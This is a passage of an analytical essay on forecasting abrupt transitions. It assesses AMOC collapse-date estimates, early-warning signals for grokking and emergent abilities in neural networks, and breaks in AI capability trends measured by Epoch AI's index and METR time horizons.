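A few months is a plausible time for surface water to lose unusual warmth or cold to the air, but it seems short for a circulation that spans an ocean. In the climate-model runs that Smolders, van Westen and Dijkstra describe in *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024), the ocean took about 300 years to settle after they held the inflow of fresh water constant. The slowing that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen measured might therefore have occurred largely at the sea surface, for example because the weather above it became more persistent.

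This would also affect the precision of the date. A 55-year window contains many recoveries that take months, so the standard error of a recovery rate of 2 per year is only about 0.27. If the circulation's own recovery rate were 0.1 per year, the standard error over the same window would be 0.06, more than half the rate itself. The 72-year range around the collapse date may be so narrow because the method measures something that recovers faster than the circulation.

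### The objections and the defence

The best-known critique is *Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components from historical data*, by Ben-Yami and colleagues. As the title indicates, they object to forecasting a date at all. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point*, cite them for the rule against extrapolating stability indicators to a future tipping time. Smolders and colleagues report substantial criticism of both the statistics behind the 2057 estimate and its reconstruction of the circulation from surface temperatures.

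Ben-Yami co-authored the study by Shin and colleagues, which argues that the circulation is probably losing stability. The critique is therefore compatible with serious concern about a collapse. The dispute is over whether a loss of stability can be used to predict the year of a collapse.

In their paper, Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen defend their work against some of these objections. They point out that their two methods give similar dates, that the fitted equation describes the temperature record well, and that circulation strength in a range of ocean and climate models follows the square-root curve of a saddle-node. They had no measurements of what drives the circulation towards collapse, so they made the simplest assumption, that it changes in a straight line over time. The logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which largely determines the gas's warming effect, has risen nearly in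 a straight line.

The evidence from other models is the best of these arguments because it does not depend on the temperature record. It supports the shape of the curve, but the models disagree widely about where the threshold lies. The agreement between the two estimates, 2057 and 2065, adds less because both methods use the same temperatures, equation and starting year. A good fit to the past also supports a forecast only weakly, since other processes can produce a similar record. The straight line is a fair guess for the past century, but whether it continues depends partly on future emissions.

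The case against the collapse date seems stronger. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen show convincingly that the statistics of North Atlantic surface temperature have changed, but their date follows only if several further assumptions all hold, and changing one of them moved it by more than half a century. However, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had only medium confidence in its assessment that a collapse this century was very unlikely, and Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen argue that climate models tend to make the circulation too stable.

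### A simulated collapse without the signals

Since no one has measured a collapse of the Atlantic circulation, researchers have studied simulated ones. In *New Physics-Based Early Warning Signal shows AMOC is on Tipping Course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2023) added fresh water to the North Atlantic in a full climate model, slowly increasing the amount over 2,200 simulated years. Fresh water makes the surface water less dense, so less of it sinks. The circulation was still moving 10 million cubic metres of water a second in year 1,750, but only 2 million a century later.

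Van Westen and colleagues then looked for the standard signals in the simulated surface temperatures and found no consistent rise in variance or autocorrelation before the collapse. Both rose at times but declined over the longer run. They also applied Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's dating method to various periods of about 150 years, roughly the length of the real record. One period ending about two centuries before the collapse gave an accurate date, but most did not.

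This is the most direct test of the dating method so far, because the researchers knew when the collapse happened, but it covers only one collapse in one model. The method worked only when variance and autocorrelation both rose, as they do in the real temperature record, and van Westen and colleagues accept that the estimate from that record could be accurate. They quote its 95% range as 2025–2095, although Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's article gives 2037–2109.

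Van Westen and colleagues propose a different signal, the amount of fresh water that the circulation carries across 34°S, at the southern edge of the Atlantic. In their simulation, this quantity reached a minimum just before the collapse, and they could estimate the date of the minimum almost a century ahead. Simpler models had already linked the quantity to the circulation's stability, so it is better supported than a signal found by searching the simulation. But the observational record is too short to tell how far away the minimum is. The simulated collapse also needed about 80 times as much fresh water as Greenland's ice currently releases, which they attribute to errors in the model's rainfall.

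Smolders and colleagues used the same simulation to search for the best places to measure slowing down, and chose salinity along 34°S. Extrapolating the salinity recovery rates to zero gave a median collapse date of year 1787, close to the simulated collapse in year 1758. Temperature along the same line gave year 1959. The close salinity match may overstate how well the method predicts collapse, because they in part chose the locations using runs of the same model.

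Smolders and colleagues then applied the method to a reconstruction of the real ocean from 1958 to 2023 and got a mean date of 2050, with 80% of the estimates between 2037 and 2064. This range is even less reliable than Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's. In the simulation, they had centuries of data and measured recovery over 70 years at a time. The real record was too short for that, so they used 10 years at a time, which gives a recovery rate of 0.5 per year a standard error of about 0.3. The range also reflects the spread among points along one line across the ocean. These points share the same water and the same years, so they can all be wrong together. Smolders and colleagues call the result a lower bound and say its agreement with the earlier estimate may be a coincidence.

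### Fifty thousand collapses

A full climate model is too slow to run thousands of times, so Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a box model in *Anticipating AMOC transitions via deep learning*. The box model reduces the ocean to five connected volumes of water. They set its constants to imitate a full climate model and added random disturbances.

The results show how hard it is to name a threshold for collapse. Without disturbances, the circulation collapsed once the slowly increasing inflow of fresh water passed 0.53 million cubic metres a second, but with disturbances it collapsed at 0.43 on average. When the inflow rose to 0.39 within 200 years, 21% of the runs collapsed although all had the same forcing, so even someone who knew the model and the future inflow perfectly could only have given a probability of collapse.

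Zhang and colleagues then chose a scenario in which the freshwater input increased over 800 years, and collected 50,000 runs that collapsed and 50,000 that did not. Two hundred years before the collapse, variance and autocorrelation were no better than chance at telling the two groups apart. In theory, these signals are reliable only when a system approaches a bifurcation slowly, and this scenario combines an approaching bifurcation with rapid forcing and random escapes. A shortage of cases can't explain the result, given the number of runs.

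They also trained a convolutional neural network, a program that learns to recognise patterns in a series, on 200-year segments of the runs. It had some skill at predicting collapse 200 years ahead. About a century before collapse, the average probability of collapse it estimated for the collapsing runs was above the 99% range for the other runs. Part of the information it uses seems to come from the shape of the fluctuations, such as how often extreme values occur, which variance and autocorrelation do not measure.

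The network was less accurate when fresh water increased faster than in its training runs. Training it on many scenarios reduced this loss of accuracy. A forecaster would therefore need to include scenarios similar to the real future without knowing what it will be.

### Matching a model to the observations

Shin and colleagues compared ocean observations with a large set of climate-model runs from 1850 to 2100. They measured autocorrelation in surface temperatures in the eastern subpolar North Atlantic, where much of the circulation's deep water forms. Autocorrelation rose from the 1990s in four observational datasets, but only from the 2040s in the average of the model runs.

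To explain the gap, Shin and colleagues used a physical measure of stability, the net amount of fresh water that the circulation brings into the Atlantic. A lower value means this transport does less to help a weakening circulation recover. In the 1990s it was about 0.1 million cubic metres a second in the reconstructed ocean but 0.22 in the model. The model reached the lower value around 2050, about when its autocorrelation started to rise. They conclude that the model is too stable and that the real circulation may reach a tipping point much earlier than such models suggest.

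Two different indicators that line up after the same shift in time are better evidence than a rise in autocorrelation alone, but this is only one match between one model and one ocean. The model's autocorrelation is also averaged over many runs, which removes most of the random variation that a single real record contains. The abrupt change that followed in the model was a sharp drop in the density of the upper Nordic Seas, which hinders the sinking of water there. The study therefore adds support for a loss of stability, but it does not add a successful forecast of a full collapse.

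This result does not necessarily contradict that of van Westen and colleagues, who used an earlier version of the same model, a different measure of surface temperature and a single run driven by fresh water instead of greenhouse gases. The two studies suggest that the signal depends heavily on where and how one looks for it, so choosing the region after seeing the data is risky.

### What training on simulations assumes

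A method trained on simulations learns how the simulated system behaves before it shifts. Using it on the real ocean assumes that the real transition has the same mechanism and similar random disturbances, and neither assumption is secure. Lohmann points out that it is unclear whether the collapses in complex climate models are true jumps between two stable states or temporary responses to the forcing. Zhang and colleagues' 100,000 runs make the score for their box model very precise, but every run contains the same simplifications, so more runs would not reduce the error those simplifications cause.

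The data preparation must also work on real observations. Zhang and colleagues removed the trend from each run by subtracting the average of the runs that did not collapse. The real Atlantic has only one history, so there is no such average to subtract. A forecaster would have to estimate the trend from that record, and subtracting the estimate could remove some of the pattern that the network learned to recognise.

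The network's probabilities also depend on the share of collapses in its training set. Half of Zhang and colleagues' runs collapsed, so the probabilities are suited to conditions in which a collapse is as likely as not. An 80% probability from the network is odds of 4 to 1. If only 21% of runs collapse, as in the faster scenario, the corrected odds are 4 × 0.21/0.79, or about 1.06 to 1, a probability of 52%. No one knows the right share for the real circulation, and it depends on future emissions.

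*AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (2025) notes that machine-learning methods for tipping points have still rarely been tested on real data. O'Brien and colleagues tried one such network on lakes, and it did poorly. A useful intermediate step would be to train a network on one climate model and test it on collapses in others, removing the trend as a real forecaster would have to. The collapse simulated by van Westen and colleagues could be one of the test cases. But their simulation needed so much computing that they could not easily repeat it in other models, so for now such a test would also have very few cases.

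## Sudden gains in neural-network training: transitions that can be repeated

A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps that reduce its error on a set of training examples. Sometimes a network fails at a task for most of its training and then masters it within relatively few steps. Researchers can study these transitions in ways that are impossible with the monsoon or the Atlantic circulation. They can repeat a small training run hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the examples. They can record every parameter at every step and keep the runs in which no transition occurred, which they need to count false alarms. They can also suppress a suspected precursor to see whether the transition still occurs.

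### Grokking

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones. Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, defines it by the long delay between the two events.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. There are 12,769 possible pairs, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon answered all of these correctly, but did badly on the other pairs until around 10,000 epochs (passes through the training examples), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

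The researchers worked out how the finished network adds. It turns each number into an angle, with 113 equal to a whole number of turns, and adds the angles. A full turn leads back to the start, as on a clock, which takes care of the remainder. The network then scores each possible answer c by

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest when c is correct. It does this at five frequencies (five values of w) and adds up the results, so that the waves reinforce one another only at the right answer.

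Nanda and colleagues then reexamined the training run with two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's error with only the five frequencies kept in its output. Excluded loss is its error on the training pairs with those frequencies removed.

| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Loss on new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
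| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

The network therefore developed its general method of addition over about 8,000 epochs, with no sign of it in the test results. Test accuracy jumped only when weight decay, which constantly pulls the parameters towards zero, removed the memorised answers.

This is good evidence that an abrupt transition can have a gradual cause, but it isn't yet a forecasting method. The researchers knew which five frequencies to follow because they had examined the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of this kind of research, notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the completed mechanism and then apply them to earlier stages of training. A hindcast has the same flaw if the forecaster used the test years to choose its predictors. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they can't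 predict when the transition will happen. They also tracked how concentrated the parameters were in a few frequencies, which doesn't require knowing the frequencies in advance, but this measure rose sharply only during cleanup, too late to give much warning.

Knowing the mechanism has helped researchers predict what can happen under given conditions. In 2023, Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, in which weight decay favours the more efficient one. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this account predicted two new effects that experiments then confirmed: a network can lose the general solution again, or acquire it only in part. Neither prediction specifies the training step at which the effect will occur.

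### Alarms from inside a training run

A usable precursor must be measurable during training. In *Predicting Grokking Long Before it Happens*, Notsawo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) used oscillations of the training loss, the error that training reduces. They trained small transformers on similar arithmetic with many combinations of weight decay and learning rate (which scales the size of each step). For each combination, they removed the slow trend from the loss over the first 400 steps and measured the variance of what remained. The pattern of this variance across the settings resembled that of accuracy on new examples after 10,000 steps. One of their networks memorised its examples within 300 steps but took about 7,000 to generalise, so a reliable prediction at step 400 would save a lot of computing.

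The method forecasts whether a network will grok, but not when. Large learning rates also increased the oscillations in the loss without producing grokking. A more basic problem is that someone who knew only the settings could have made a fair forecast without looking at the loss, because networks generalised most often at small learning rates and small weight decay. Comparing runs with identical settings but different seeds would be a better test. Variance is a standard early-warning signal, but comparing it between runs does not test for critical slowing down, which would require checking whether variance rises within each run.

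*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) proposes a measure called the commutator defect. To compute it, Xu updates the network on one batch of training examples, A, and then on another, B, then starts again from the same parameters and updates on B before A. The defect is the distance between the two results, scaled by the sizes of the steps. It is zero if the order makes no difference, and a large value means that learning from one batch changes what the network learns from the other. Xu raises an alarm when the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its level at the start of training.

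Xu tested the alarm on two artificial tasks: translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions, and counting how many brackets are open at each point in a sequence. Of 29 runs, 27 grokked. The alarm came before grokking in 26 of these, once by only 200 steps, and never came in the other. That is a high hit rate, but the alarm gives little indication of when grokking will occur. Within each group in the table, the runs differ only in their seed.

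| Task and learning rate | Alarm (step) | Grokking (step) |
|---|---|---|
| Commands, 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 |
| | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| | 1,500 | 16,000 |
| Brackets, 0.001 | 200 | 2,900 |
| | 200 | 4,400 |
| | 200 | 7,500 |
| Brackets, 0.0001 | 1,000 | 44,000 |
| | 9,000 | 32,000 |
| | 13,500 | 29,000 |

In the second group all three alarms came at step 200, and in the third the earliest alarm preceded the latest transition.

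Xu nevertheless suggests that the lead time is predictable, because on the commands task it closely follows a power law, growing with the grokking step raised to the power 1.18. But a forecaster doesn't know the grokking step in advance, and the fit is close largely because the lead time is the grokking step minus the alarm step, which is usually small. If the alarm had gone off at step 1,000 in every run, whatever the network was doing, a run that grokked at step 1,800 would have had a lead of 800 steps, and one that grokked at step 115,000 a lead of 114,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 1.19, nearly the same as Xu's.

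The claim of "no false positives" is also weaker than it sounds. It refers to six control runs without weight decay, none of which grokked, but a run that never groks is a false positive if the alarm goes off in it. Xu mentions that in earlier work on modular arithmetic, curvature (which the defect measures) grew 30 to 50 times in runs that never grokked. That is well past the tenfold part of the rule, so some of those runs may have set off the alarm.

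The interventions are better evidence that the defect is involved in grokking. On the brackets task, a single push that increased the defect brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500. On the commands task, the same kind of push prevented grokking within the training time allowed, while milder noise brought it forward a little. Removing the updates that Xu associates with the defect delayed or prevented grokking on every task. No one could run such an experiment on the monsoon. Still, a quantity can be necessary for a transition without being a good predictor of when it will happen.

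Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, forecast when a network will grok. Their index is 1 when the network's internal activity varies equally in all directions and 0 when it varies in only one. In all ten runs, the index fell below 0.609 before the network grokked, on average 1,020 steps earlier. They calculate that ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and ten is a small number for runs that take so little compute. They also fitted a formula that converts the index into the training time remaining before grokking. Its forecasts came 12,370 steps ahead on average, with a 95% range of 6,000 steps either way, about half the lead time.

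The threshold was different for another task. In a simpler type of network, the index fell but grokking did not follow. Truong and colleagues conclude that the fall is necessary for grokking but not sufficient. Falls without grokking are false alarms for a forecaster, and the record of ten out of ten does not include them.

The same precursor may not suit every case of grokking. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyses a model simple enough to solve mathematically, and finds that starting values, the strength of the pattern, weight decay and the amount of data jointly determine how long generalisation is delayed. Networks with similar learning curves can therefore generalise late for different reasons. Some have nearly learned the pattern already, but leftover fitting to irrelevant details keeps their accuracy down. Pooling such runs would raise the same problem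 as pooling lakes that shift for different reasons.

### Does the scoring create the jump?

Transitions also appear when researchers compare trained models of different sizes. In 2022, Wei and colleagues drew attention to tasks on which small language models score no better than chance, but scores rise suddenly above some model size. They called these abilities emergent. The loss on ordinary text, by contrast, falls smoothly and predictably as models grow.

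Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring creates many of these jumps. Language models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If errors are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the accuracy per token raised to the tenth power.

| Accuracy per token | Correct ten-token answers |
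|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose per-token accuracy rises steadily from 50% to 80% seems to make little progress, but the rise from 80% to 99% takes it from rarely succeeding to succeeding almost every time. On a test of 500 questions, the model at 50% would probably get none or one right, a score indistinguishable from zero.

If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, accuracy per token is a good precursor, because forecasters can extrapolate it and then calculate the score. The jump in the score is still real for users, since a computer program with one wrong token may not run. The calculation also magnifies errors. For ten-token answers, a forecast of 97% accuracy per token when the true figure is 95% leads forecasters to expect 74% correct answers instead of 60%.

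Scoring does not explain every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored two well-known tests by the probability that models gave to the correct answer. This measure can change smoothly, but they still found that improvement began abruptly. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) cite Schaeffer and colleagues themselves for the finding that 8% of the sharpest jumps in a large collection of tests remained.

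### The same model with different seeds

Most studies of model size train one model at each size. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks formed two clusters by accuracy, those that had learned a method that works for longer numbers and those that had not. As network size increased, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

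A gradual change can look abrupt. Suppose the chance of learning a skill is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes, and a laboratory trains one model of each size. In about 57% of cases it will see a clean jump, where every model below a certain size fails and every larger one succeeds. But the jump can fall in any of the four gaps between sizes, so a second laboratory using the same method with different random seeds could report a different threshold without either laboratory having made a mistake.

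The two clusters persisted when Zhao and colleagues replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure based on the loss of the worst token in each answer. This is evidence that continuous scoring does not always smooth out a jump. Models of the same size can also differ completely, which suggests that an ability does not become available at one particular size.

To study a real language model with limited compute, they took the half-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, randomised its last attention layer and its output layer, and trained it further. They did this 80 times for each mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most of the trained models scored near zero. At 10%, some still scored near zero while others scored 25% or more, and above 20%, all of them scored at least 25%. A model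 three times as large succeeded consistently when MMLU questions made up 10% of the mixture.

This supports the main result, but it concerns a modest ability. The questions have four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the models in the low cluster had not learned to reply in the required format. Randomising some layers of a trained model is also only a rough substitute for retraining it from scratch.

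*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) addresses the second weakness. It examines Pythia language models at five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten full training runs at each size. Abilities appeared abruptly, at random times during training, when the model learned certain attention patterns (which earlier words it draws on). These patterns may explain the jump, but like the westerly winds over Kerala, they appear too late to give much warning.

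The work on seeds suggests that forecasters could predict the probability that a model of a given size will have an ability, instead of the size at which the ability appears. That size depends partly on luck, but the probability can change smoothly with size, so forecasters could estimate it at several sizes and extrapolate. A result from Zhao and colleagues shows a limit of this approach. In the addition task, no network with fewer than three layers succeeded, and successful runs appeared suddenly at three, so the smaller networks showed no trend to extrapolate.

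### Forecasts by fine-tuning

Snell and colleagues tried to forecast an ability while every available model still scored at chance. Their method relies on fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on examples of one task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would, and using more examples makes it appear in even weaker ones.

They measure the strength of a model by its loss L on ordinary text, in units called nats. A model whose loss is 0.1 nats lower gives the correct next token about 10% more probability on average. Its score on a task is then

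score = B + A × max(E − L, 0)

B is the score at chance, A is the slope, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. With B at 25%, A at 100 percentage points per nat and E at 1.9, a model with a loss of 2.0 scores 25% and one with a loss of 1.8 scores 35%. The forecast takes three steps:

1. Fine-tune saved versions of a small model on different amounts of task data, and test each one.
2. Fit the formula to all the results, letting E depend on the number of examples D through E = k(log D)^α + C.
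3. Extend the curve down to the few examples that a user would put in an ordinary prompt. This gives the forecast of E without fine-tuning.

This example assumes α = 1 for simplicity. If the ability appears at a loss of 2.20 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples and at 2.10 after 1,000, the loss at which it appears falls by 0.10 for each eightfold reduction in examples. Extrapolating to a prompt with five examples gives a forecast of 1.85. Small errors grow because the extrapolation covers a factor of 200, while the data span only a factor of eight. If the loss for 1,000 examples is really 2.12, the forecast becomes 1.92.

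Snell and colleagues fitted the curve to versions of the 3-billion-parameter model from OpenLLaMA, a series of openly published models, and compared the forecast with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. All four forecasts met their criterion for success, which was to be within 0.1 nats of the loss at which the ability appeared. They then withheld the stronger versions of the 3-billion-parameter model to see how early the forecast would still have succeeded.

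| Test | What it measures | Farthest successful forecast, as a multiple of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 4.3 |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems | 3.9 |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 2.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 1.9 |

The figure for GSM8K is generous, because a later forecast made with more data failed. The window of 0.1 nats is also wider than it looks. In a separate case study, the researchers forecast that Meta's LLaMA 2 models would start to solve the hard programming problems in the APPS test at a loss 0.15 nats below that of the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters. They estimated that reaching this loss would take about 325 billion parameters. At the same rate, a drop of 0.1 nats corresponds to a 2.8-fold increase in size. Loss falls faster with size in smaller models, so the window probably covered a smaller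 increase in the four tests, but it may still have been a large part of the lead.

These are hindcasts on four tasks that Snell and colleagues chose because larger models could already do them. They show that the method can locate a transition that is coming, but not how often it would forecast a transition that doesn't happen. The researchers also compared several versions of the formula on the same four tasks, and the version they use generally did best, which may make the method look somewhat more accurate than it is. They could not check the APPS forecast, because LLaMA 2 has no larger version. A published forecast for a model still in training would be a better test.

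The work on seeds raises another problem for the method, which assumes that the loss on ordinary text determines whether a model has the ability. Snell and colleagues found that models of different sizes with the same loss had similar scores, which supports this assumption. But when Zhao and colleagues compared 80 seeds, the training loss formed one smooth cluster while the MMLU results split into two. Close to a transition, then, two models with nearly the same loss may differ in whether they have the ability. The range that Snell and colleagues give reflects uncertainty about a single threshold, and would have to be wider to cover a new run with another seed.

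### What repeated runs cannot supply

Each of these methods requires a named ability and a test for it. The progress measures for addition apply only to small networks that add in this way, and forecasting by fine-tuning requires hundreds of examples of the task. Repeating a run a thousand times does not show which abilities to test for. Snell and colleagues hope forecasts could eventually cover dangerous abilities such as deception, but a developer would first need a test for deception and examples to train on. They also caution that fine-tuning may work less well for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform.

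Repeated runs are also scarce at the largest scale. Xu's biggest network had about 1.5 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues used a model with 1.5 billion, but retrained only a copy with some layers randomised. They describe training many seeds at large scale as prohibitively expensive. A developer that trains its largest model once and finds an ability missing has learned little about the next attempt, because at the usual 95% confidence level, one failure is compatible with any chance of success up to 95%. Ten failures in a row would lower that limit to 26%.

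## Shifts in AI capability trends: few breaks and untested precursors

Researchers can repeat small training runs but not the history of AI progress as a whole, so forecasters have few past examples of sudden changes in what the best systems can do. Before forecasting another, they must decide what would count as one, because there is no official rule like the one the India Meteorological Department uses to declare the monsoon's onset.

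### Choosing the predictand

The simplest choice is a jump on one benchmark. ARC-AGI-3, for example, is a test made up of interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported a best AI score of 0.5% in March 2026 and 30% in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the foundation published on 3 September, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's context. A forecast that some system would reach 90% by that day was therefore correct only if the second harness counts.

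A composite index depends less on any one test. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the formula for a similar index of mathematics tests, in which the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Analysts look for the values that best reproduce all the results together. The Epoch Capabilities Index gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, which fixes the scale.

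The size of a point still depends on the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index with IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 is not the same gain in intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130. "Twice as fast" therefore means twice as many points a year, and a different scale could make the same history look like steady progress. Researchers also choose how many scales to use. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) splits the index into fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and older question-answering tests, so a forecaster could find a break on one axis and none on another.

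The third option is a change in doubling time. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software tasks that a model can complete, counted in the time they take a human expert. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out the calculation. The chance that a model completes a task is

p = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the human time, h is the model's time horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With β = 1 and a horizon of 60 minutes, the model has an 80% chance of completing a 15-minute task. Its 80% horizon is therefore a quarter of its 50% horizon, and a forecast has to specify which one it concerns.

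METR's 2025 paper estimated a doubling time of 207 days, which multiplies the time horizon by 3.4 each year. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) estimated 89 days for data since 2024, which multiplies it by 17. Most of that gap comes from the choice of starting year. In the same January data, the doubling time is 196 days when measured from 2019 and 131 days when measured from 2023.

METR's measure has also nearly run out of tasks. METR treats horizons above 16 hours as unreliable, and the website Globaia puts the longest horizon in April 2026 at roughly 17 hours. Another change in the doubling time could now happen without the measure showing it.

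### One break, in 2024

The most detailed evidence for a trend break comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. Epoch AI fitted two straight lines, joined at a breakpoint, to the 17 models that set a new record on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 breakpoint dates and kept the one with the smallest squared error.

The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 85% faster using the unrounded slopes. The 90% range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for the date is March 2023 to August 2024. The Bayes factor in favour of a break was 5.7, so if a break and a single straight line were equally likely beforehand, the break now has about an 85% chance. Epoch AI did not compare the break with smooth exponential growth, and it acknowledges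 in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that real accelerations might be more continuous.

The earlier trend rests on only six of the 17 records, and three of those fall within two months. Between January 2022 and the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the record rose from 110.0 to 125.8, or about 14 points a year. Over the next eleven months it rose by less than one point. The slope of 8.3 therefore averages a fast rise and a near standstill, and the "break" could be the end of a pause. The early scores are too uncertain to settle this, since GPT-4's interval runs from 115 to 133. If the trend did break, the precursor to look for is something new in 2024, but if a pause ended, it is something that was missing only in 2023.

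METR's time horizons also show an acceleration, which Epoch AI puts at 40% and dates to October 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates its start to February or March 2024. The accelerations in the two measures give forecasters at most one independent case, because both measures follow many of the same models, from the same few companies, and rely heavily on programming and mathematics. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* suggests that a shared fault in measurement could explain both accelerations.

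The popular explanation for the faster trend is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. OpenAI released the first, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that the faster trend began months earlier and includes several models without this training.

The fitting method may explain part of the mismatch. Two lines that must meet cannot represent a sudden jump, so the steeper line starts before the jump to reach the higher level. Epoch AI's two slopes differ by 7.1 points per year, so a 3-point jump in September 2024 would move the meeting point back by 3/7.1 of a year, or about five months, to April. The early date is weaker evidence against the explanation than it looks, though the earlier models on the faster trend still count against it.

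### Which curve forecasts best?

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves on four measures: its index, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, the mathematics index, and WeirdML V2, a machine-learning test. It fitted each curve to the early data, scored the curve's predictions for later models, then added one observation and repeated the process. The main score was the prediction error over the following six months.

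Three of the four measures showed an acceleration. On these three, fitting one line to reasoning models and another to the rest gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. But several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. The two-line fit also relies on hindsight, because Epoch AI knew by 2026 to separate reasoning models from the rest, and no forecaster knew this in early 2024.

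WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools, and developers have not trained models for this setting as they have for ordinary programming. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a break could easily go undetected.

Scores from 2026 allow a stricter check of the 2024 break, because Epoch AI fitted it to data that ended in December 2025. A single straight line through the same 17 records rises by 10.9 points a year. The table extends both fits and compares them with Epoch AI's later records. The GPT-6 Astra record comes from Epoch AI's September page on that model.

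| Model | Date in 2026 | Score | Forecast with 2024 break | Forecast from single line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.9 | 154.0 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.9 | 155.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.9 | 156.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 167 | 166.6 | 159.4 |

The fit with a break is off by less than a point each time, while the single line is 4.6 points too low in March and 7.6 points too low by September. Epoch AI has recalculated the index since the original fit, but this changed the recent record scores by little more than a point. The faster pace was therefore real on this scale and lasted. The same table shows no second break by September 2026.

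Ge and colleagues had argued in February 2026 that progress might soon level off. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models and found that its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, had already passed on 6 June 2025. They also proposed a model with separate curves for base and reasoning ability:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Each part follows its own S-curve, and the reasoning part is zero for models without reasoning training. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning sustained overall progress after base models slowed, and the total would also level off without another breakthrough.

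The two-part model had a mean squared error of 204, compared with 340 for METR's exponential and 27 for the simple S-curve. Ge and colleagues caution that the comparison is not fair. METR's curve minimises errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which puts it at a disadvantage when errors are measured in the horizon itself. The two-part model also has more parameters, and all these errors were calculated on the data used to fit the models.

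Later data count against both of their curves. An S-curve of this type reaches half its final height at its inflection point, so METR's estimates of 91 and 110 minutes for models released in April and July 2025 imply a ceiling of about 200 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released that November and not in their data, had a horizon of nearly five hours, and by April 2026 the longest horizon was about 17 hours. The two-part model is harder to reject in principle, but its forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026. Starting from five hours in November, a seven-month doubling time gives about 8 hours in April, and an 89-day doubling time gives about 16. The faster exponential came closest to the 17-hour figure, though METR distrusts estimates in that range.

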